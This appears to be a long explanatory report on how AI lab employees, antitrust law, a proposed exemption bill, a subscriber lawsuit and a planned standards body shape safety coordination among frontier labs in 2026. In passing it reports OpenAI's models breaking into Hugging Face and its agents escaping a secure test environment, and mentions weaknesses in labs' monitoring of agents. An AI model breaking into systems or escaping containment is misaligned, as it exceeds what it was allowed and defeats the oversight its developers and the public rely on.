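In early 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) pressed Anthropic to let the armed forces use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites reporting that the hardest question was about data anyone can buy, such as records of people's movements and web browsing. Government agencies already buy such data without a warrant, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of each citizen.

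Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that they also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not agree to the Pentagon's terms.

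By that evening, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. They wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies and hoped each would give in for fear that the other would. They added that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). The signatories were trying to create common knowledge, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their stated aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity".

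The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that signatories were current employees but let them stay anonymous in public, and about half of the first 450 gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Verification was important because employees had to believe the list was genuine to learn from it where their counterparts stood, and friends at the other company could vouch for only a few of the hundreds of names.

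Support grew quickly. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI on February 28, and TechRadar later put the total at almost 1,000. The February signatories were only about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's staff, who numbered fewer than 10,000. By comparison, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023.

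The letter also had a problem that more signatures could not solve. Anthropic's refusal left valuable government work for another company to take, which made the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. Knowing that a rival will hold firm gives a company reason to do the same in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where it gains by giving in whatever the rival does. The signatories appealed to their leaders' principles but didn't threaten to do anything that would have made giving in worse for their employers.

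### What OpenAI agreed

On February 27 the administration said it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fewer than 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by then.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its limits on weapons and surveillance refer mainly to existing law and policy. OpenAI argued that it could enforce its limits in other ways. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, and some of its engineers would have security clearance to work with the government.

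Transformer found the original wording weak because it prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of "private information", and the government might not consider purchased data private. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant. It was also unclear what would happen if OpenAI's safety software blocked something that the contract allowed.

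On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly prohibits the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The amendment addressed Transformer's main example, but it covers only intentional surveillance. The published text also doesn't settle whether OpenAI can block a lawful use. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

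This was a partial success for the protesters, but they weren't solely responsible for it. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, and the press had found specific faults in the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, still resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

### Support in court

On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against its designation. A few hours later, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief (an argument from people who aren't parties to a case) supporting the company. More than 100 of Google's AI staff had already written to Dean asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder.

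The chief executives were far less friendly to each other. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amodei had called OpenAI's approach to the contract "safety theater". Employees of rival labs can evidently cooperate while their leaders feud.

In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026), Alex Irpan of Google DeepMind accepted that the government could cancel a contract it disliked, but thought that blacklisting Anthropic was a vindictive overreach. He expected the risk to his career to be small. Signing was probably fairly safe, because the brief was addressed to a court and didn't require Google or OpenAI to give up anything. OpenAI had itself told the government that it opposed the blacklisting.

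### Google's contract and the April letter

Google was still negotiating, and on April 27 its employees sent another letter. It urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash* reports that more than 600 people had signed, including directors and vice-presidents. The total later reached about 1,000. Google confirmed its deal on April 28. The Decoder reports that the company had signed it on the day the letter arrived, so the letter almost certainly came too late.

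The improvements OpenAI won in March evidently did not become a minimum for its competitors, even though OpenAI had asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and employees of OpenAI and Google had campaigned together. Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording created no enforceable obligation. Google must also adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own.

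Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse in response. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the Pentagon could still buy the analysis.

Nolan's sources offer several reasons why Google's employees had less influence in 2026. Layoffs had made them less secure, and some feared that AI would replace them. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract. By April, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would achieve little. Google had also seen that refusing had hurt Anthropic.

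In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. That decision was much easier than the one its employees wanted in April, because Google could leave one weapons contest without challenging the government's general terms.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Campaign | Demand | Support | Tactic | Outcome |
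|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a drone project | Thousands | Petition, resignations | Google didn't renew the contract |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Bring Altman back | More than 700 of about 770 | Threat to leave together | Success within days |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns | 13 | Open letter | Some protection in a later law |
| SB 1047 letter, 2024 | Sign the bill | More than 100 | Letter to the governor | Veto |
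| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Almost 1,000 | Letter across two companies | Both companies signed deals, but OpenAI strengthened its terms |
| Google letter, 2026 | Refuse classified work | About 1,000 | Petition | Google signed |

A believable threat to leave seems to matter more than the number of signatures. Most of OpenAI's staff had other jobs they could go to in 2023, and some of Google's staff resigned in 2018. The 2026 letters were mostly appeals rather than threats to leave. It also helps if the people receiving the demand can grant it themselves. OpenAI's board could do that, but no lab could in the case of SB 1047. Timing matters too, because once a company has signed a contract, amending the terms is easier than withdrawing.

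Employees have the most trouble winning demands that would hand business to a competitor. A campaign at one company can't solve that problem, so the idea behind the cross-company letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was sound. For it to work, employees at every company the Pentagon might turn to, including xAI, would have needed to make a serious threat before any of those companies signed a deal. The letter covered only Google and OpenAI.

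Employees' influence on politics at OpenAI in autumn 2026 fits this pattern. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped change the company's policy. OpenAI replied that its positions depended on what it saw in its technology, and people close to the companies pointed to a wider political backlash against AI. All these explanations may be partly right. But the changes were relatively easy concessions, because none of them required OpenAI to give up a product or let a rival get ahead.

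OpenAI was much less tolerant when it believed that employees had mishandled information. On October 1, 2026, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 joint paper on readable reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information in a matter involving their work with an outside evaluation organisation. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

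All three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell people outside the company. That would weaken the informal channels between labs and between labs and their evaluators.

### Leaving alone

One person's resignation rarely does a lab much harm, but it can attract enormous attention. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

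In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the danger but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

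Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation was therefore evidence of how an insider judged the risk, not of misconduct at Anthropic.

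The response from people who stayed was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. At least one other current employee publicly agreed with Coxon. Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, and they could keep arguing inside the company after he left.

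Coxon also urged other staff to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If only the most worried researchers follow that advice, a lab will lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, his move at least strengthened safety research at a competitor, whereas Coxon left the industry.

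Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower AI development. The resignation may have added to the pressure on him, but people who had kept their jobs were already giving similar warnings. Two days before Coxon's announcement, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Hours before the announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

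## Does antitrust law allow rival labs to coordinate on safety?

American law probably allows rival labs to share safety findings, and it protects their right to lobby the government together. Agreeing to delay model releases would be much riskier legally, even if the delay made everyone safer. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, and AI companies compete largely by releasing better models sooner.

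### The rules on agreements

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can be unwritten, and courts often infer one from messages and behaviour. But if OpenAI delays a model after seeing Anthropic delay one, and neither has promised the other anything, that is parallel conduct, which is legal. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs can't bring a case on parallel conduct alone and must also offer facts that suggest an agreement.

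A lab can therefore slow down publicly and hope that its rivals follow, which can be enough to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The legal risk begins when the labs discuss slowing down, because a plaintiff could use the same frank conversation that raises each lab's confidence in the other as evidence of an agreement.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, regardless of motive or effect. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. A lab facing a per se charge might never get to present evidence that a model was dangerous.

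Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the danger was real. The justices reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may bar agencies from trading competition for safety.

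Judges also have reason to suspect companies that hold back a technology together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. AI labs say slower progress would protect the public, but a court would depend heavily on the labs' own evidence to distinguish their case from the carmakers'.

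Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and the companies agree to a six-month delay that makes those subscriptions worth 5% less during that time. The subscribers would lose $60 million and could recover $180 million.

Companies have much more freedom to work together when they ask the government to act. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to railroads that had campaigned together for laws against trucking companies, even though they wanted to harm a competitor. This protection covers only the request, so companies can still break the law if they privately agree to do what they asked the government to require while they wait for an answer.

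### Four things that labs might do together

A researcher who tells a rival lab that a model failed a safety test isn't limiting what either company sells, so courts would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition. The legal risk grows if the conversation moves on to launch dates or prices, because a competitor could use them to judge how hard it needs to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic went well beyond conversation in 2025 when they tested each other's models, and no antitrust case seems to have followed.

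Petitioning the government carries even less antitrust risk. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort, so the protection for petitioning should cover the people who signed it. But a judge can let plaintiffs use a petition as evidence of what companies intended to do among themselves.

Adopting a common test is usually lawful too, because it helps customers compare products. Problems arise when some competitors control the test. In 1980, makers of steel conduit (pipe that protects electrical wiring) packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Many governments copied the association's code into law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that packing the meeting did not count as petitioning a government, so the steel companies could be liable. A safety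 test for AI could raise the same concern if the largest labs wrote it and only they could afford to pass it.

An agreement to delay a release carries the most antitrust risk of the four. According to Just Security's 2026 legal analysis, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, if labs agreed to give only trusted partners access to new models at first, so that Chinese companies take longer to copy them, the agreement could look like a limit on output and therefore be illegal per se. Even a more modest plan could be risky. A recent executive order asks labs to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. If several labs wanted to offer 90 days, each might be afraid to do so alone, but fear of an antitrust case would probably stop them from agreeing to do it together. They could still ask the government to require 90 days from everyone, which would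 count as petitioning.

### How legal caution limits researchers

Most researchers don't know these distinctions, so they have to ask a lawyer. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other labs directly, and that slow legal review discourages busy researchers from asking permission. Employees of some leading developers have said in off-the-record meetings that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they don't collaborate more. Just Security also quotes a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, which predicted that without official guidance, lawyers at the leading companies were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees".

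In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. Another law reduces the legal risk for joint research ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than a call about a flaw found that morning.

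The labs' main formal meeting place is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum brings its members' specialists together, publishes technical guidance on subjects such as testing, and helps members share information about threats. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

Lawyers restrict what people can discuss even at the Forum. In 2026 testimony, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said that distillation by Chinese companies had helped cut the lead of American models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6. Each lab sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so labs could catch more by sharing information. For example, they could exchange hashed prompts, which show whether two companies received the same text without revealing it. But Meserole said that antitrust law had made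 members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

The Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, so its director had a reason to emphasise the problem. The example is still persuasive, because every member loses money when a foreign company copies its models, and rivalry alone doesn't easily explain why they haven't worked together to stop it. If lawyers discourage members from discussing copying, they are likely to be much stricter about discussions of slowing down.

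But antitrust law has not stopped the labs from writing joint papers or testing each other's models. Those were planned projects, which lawyers had time to review. Legal caution probably does more to prevent quick, unplanned exchanges, like the phone calls between steel engineers that von Hippel described. Antitrust may also be an excuse for not cooperating. Just Security, whose writers helped develop the idea for new legislation, concedes that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation as well.

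### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would create an antitrust exemption for work on six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
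- help with making cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers
- unauthorised access to AI systems

The exemption would change the law most for agreed delays:

| Act | Under current law | Under the bill |
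|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test result | Probably lawful | Protected if the purpose is to address a listed risk |
| Petitioning the government | Protected | No change |
| Adopting a common test | Usually lawful | Shared testing work protected, but a rule that limits releases needs advance notice |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | Protected, with advance notice to the Justice Department |

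Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other aim. A lab that was behind could find this hard to prove, because a delay by the leader would also help it catch up. The exemption would be a defence, so customers could still sue and make the companies prove in court that they qualified for it.

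The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that met all these conditions, but would have to show that the delay would probably increase the listed risks overall. An administration that thought a pause would let China take the lead might try this. The companies' notices to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the public would not learn from them what the labs had agreed. The text also rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but it applies this safeguard only to information sharing, not to agreed delays.

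The bill would make it easier for researchers at different labs to talk, but it would also make their conversations more formal. A lab that receives information would be protected only if it used it for security and had internal controls to limit other uses. If two friends swapped test results by phone, protection would therefore depend on procedures the recipient's employer had already set up.

In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a defence against China, and Banks says America must not lose the AI race. That is an odd argument for a law that would let labs slow down together, but it helps explain the unusual mix of supporters. They include Google, the America First Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as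 supporters.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for this kind of law. Companies used to hesitate to warn one another about cyberattacks, and in April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop them. Doubts remained, partly because the agencies' statement couldn't prevent lawsuits by private parties or states, so Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. A stopgap measure now keeps that law's protections in place only until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

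Schiff and Banks also tried a faster route, through the annual defence bill. The amendment they submitted on July 13 would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay (Congressional Record, 2026), whereas the later bill also covers the agreement itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation at one stage of the negotiations.

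The House version of the separate bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and had moved no further by late August, according to FastDemocracy (2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In the September 12 essay that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the same day, Dario Amodei recognised that antitrust law might hinder a joint slowdown. He wanted the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least enable them to talk. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

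Altman disagreed about the waiver. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did "not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving people confidence in the labs' work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Each of them was probably right about different steps. A lab doesn't need a waiver to publish its test results, invite outside assessors or slow down by itself, but it would need one to agree with its competitors on how fast to go. Amodei's proposal included both Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, which raises little antitrust risk, and a common pace, which the labs would have to negotiate.

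A waiver from the administration would also have protected the labs less than Amodei's wording suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress could bar a company's customers from suing. Some customers sued six days after the essay appeared.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

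The plaintiffs say the companies did most of their coordinating on September 12. According to Eastman's *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026), they also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, and they cite the employees' July statement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. That concession fits the law on petitioning and suggests that the plaintiffs are using the July statement as evidence of a private deal, not as an offence in itself.

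A 1939 Supreme Court case shows how plaintiffs might win. In 1934, a manager of two cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors proposing restrictions on cheap screenings, and each letter named all eight as recipients. The distributors then adopted much of the plan. The Court inferred an agreement, partly because each distributor had known that the others were considering the same proposal. A court could treat Amodei's essay like the manager's letter, and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The common knowledge that makes public statements useful for coordination can also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

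But the film distributors all changed their contracts, while the labs had not settled what a slower pace meant, so it is much less clear what they agreed to do. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement made the companies' products worse. OpenAI's two-week training pause ended before Amodei's essay came out, and the break-in at Hugging Face was reason enough for the pause. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said in late September that it was pausing training again because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. A lab that stops training because of its own accident is acting independently, which antitrust law allows.

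The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also made a safety argument, saying that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies were allowed to control its safety through private agreements. So the two sides may agree about the danger but disagree about who should deal with it.

The case appears to have produced no important ruling by early December 2026. Even a weak lawsuit can affect behaviour. If this one survives the companies' early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, including messages between employees of different labs. A cautious lawyer would tell researchers to stop writing such messages. Altman still told the UN Security Council five days after the suit that OpenAI would slow down, but a chief executive announcing his own company's plans takes much less legal risk than two researchers comparing their companies' plans.

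### Objections to an exemption

*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Republican senators criticised the idea of an exemption on September 15, before the lawsuit. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the same day whether companies that asked for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions were sincere.

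Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted Congress itself to regulate AI. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This approach raises a serious objection to an antitrust exemption. If AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, Congress can order one for every company and punish those that ignore it. An exemption would leave the decision to the companies with the most money at stake, and they could abandon the slowdown whenever it stopped suiting them.

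The objection is strong against a broad exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about one. It is weaker against the Schiff–Banks bill, which limits the purpose of agreements and lets the government challenge them. Congress also moves slowly, while labs that discover a shared danger might need to act together within days. A law permitting them to do so would not stop Congress from imposing stricter rules later.

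In October, the administration accused the labs of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. An agreed delay would be a poor way to do that, because it would bind only the companies that joined, and everyone else could use the time to catch up. The accusation makes more sense for safety standards that customers or governments later require from every developer, because a small company might not be able to afford the tests.

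Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce article in November also opposed a formal exemption. Several favoured guidance from the agencies, which officials can change more easily than a law. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would probably be enough to let researchers share test results, but it wouldn't protect labs from another lawsuit like the subscribers'.

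### From talks to a standards body

While politicians argued about an antitrust exemption, three labs began work on a standards body, which they could try to set up without one. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release.

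Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Contacts between the three labs are therefore turning into an institution with its own rules and chief executive. The published accounts describe it as a company project and don't attribute it to friendships.

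The labs took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to police brokers. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and most brokers have to join. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government.

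This choice makes the body more vulnerable under antitrust law because, without federal supervision, its standards would be private agreements between competitors, like the fire-safety code in the conduit case. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the biggest companies writing them. The labs could partly address this complaint by giving smaller developers and independent experts a real vote, which would also help them in court.

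The body's enforcement powers, which are still undecided, will determine how much it can achieve and how much legal risk it carries. Few courts would object if it only published test results, but a lab could ignore a bad score and release the model anyway. The power to block a release might restrain labs, but it would make the body's rules look much more like an agreement to limit output. The Information reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

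## Do labs founded by departing researchers spread caution or add competitors?

Researchers who think their employer is too careless can leave and start a breakaway lab without a rival's consent or an antitrust exemption. The most successful breakaway lab is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. Other labs now follow some careful practices that Anthropic followed first, but Anthropic has also become one of the strongest competitors in the race that worried its founders. Whether leaving was worthwhile depends largely on what the founders would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI.

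### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his team had launched GPT-2 and GPT-3. Around the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denies leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell AI, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He says they disagreed about how to do such things carefully and honestly. Business Today (2026) quotes him asking why anyone would argue "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were running towards something, not away from it.

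These accounts all suit a company that presents itself as more trustworthy than OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, draws on interviews with people at both companies and describes a messier break. Some of the quarrels were about policy. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies, and later link them to the US government, as a step towards international control of advanced AI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw this as a way to raise money by selling human-level AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting.

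Other quarrels were about power and credit. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Dario was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. By March 2020 the executives were writing hostile reviews of one another. When Altman asked Dario to stay, Dario demanded to report directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds plenty of support in the Journal's account for the view that safety concerns led to Anthropic's founding, but it also finds personal slights and power struggles. Amodei might therefore have left even if OpenAI had met every safety demand, which makes it harder to judge what Anthropic's founding achieved.

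### What the founders built differently

Shortly before leaving, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That duty protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't force them to, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. Its power to elect directors grows until it can choose a majority of the board, according to Augment's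 *Anthropic's S-1*.

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more direct authority than Anthropic's Trust has, yet it lost a fight with the company's staff and investors within five days. Directors chosen by the Trust could come under the same pressure if they tried to stop a profitable model. They might find it easier to resist because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission, but they don't seem to have faced a public dispute on that scale.

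Anthropic's research policy was also different. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds: making models more capable, training them to be helpful and honest, and testing whether that training works. Anthropic generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress elsewhere.

### The argument for being at the frontier

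In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach summarises the founders' thesis in two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful labs help to build it, so careful labs should be among the leaders. The second is that competition over safety will then lead other labs to raise their standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

*Core views on AI safety* gives several reasons safety researchers need the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method behaves as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers may need one to prove it.

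These are good reasons for access to frontier models, but a lab doesn't have to build a model to study it. METR and Apollo Research do valuable work on other companies' systems, and METR has found weaknesses in how labs monitor their own AI agents. Labs gave outsiders much less access in 2021, so the research argument for founding a new lab was stronger then. But independent researchers still need an invitation, while Anthropic can experiment on its own model whenever it likes.

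A frontier lab should also find it easier to influence governments, which want to know what the newest models can do. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 before it became law and has campaigned for a national transparency standard that would apply to itself and its rivals, according to Fortune (2025). It also supports export controls on advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells those chips, replied that Anthropic's approach was not a race to the top.

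This kind of influence has clear limits, because a lab's technical standing can get it a meeting with officials who have already decided against what it wants. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the government turned to OpenAI within hours. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September, just before Amodei called for slower development, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

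### Do rivals copy Anthropic?

The claim that rivals copy good practice is the hardest part of the thesis to test. Safety frameworks are the best-known example, though governments were also asking for them. Amodei gave another example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He recalled that other labs started teams for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, after recruits told those labs they had chosen Anthropic because of its work in this area.

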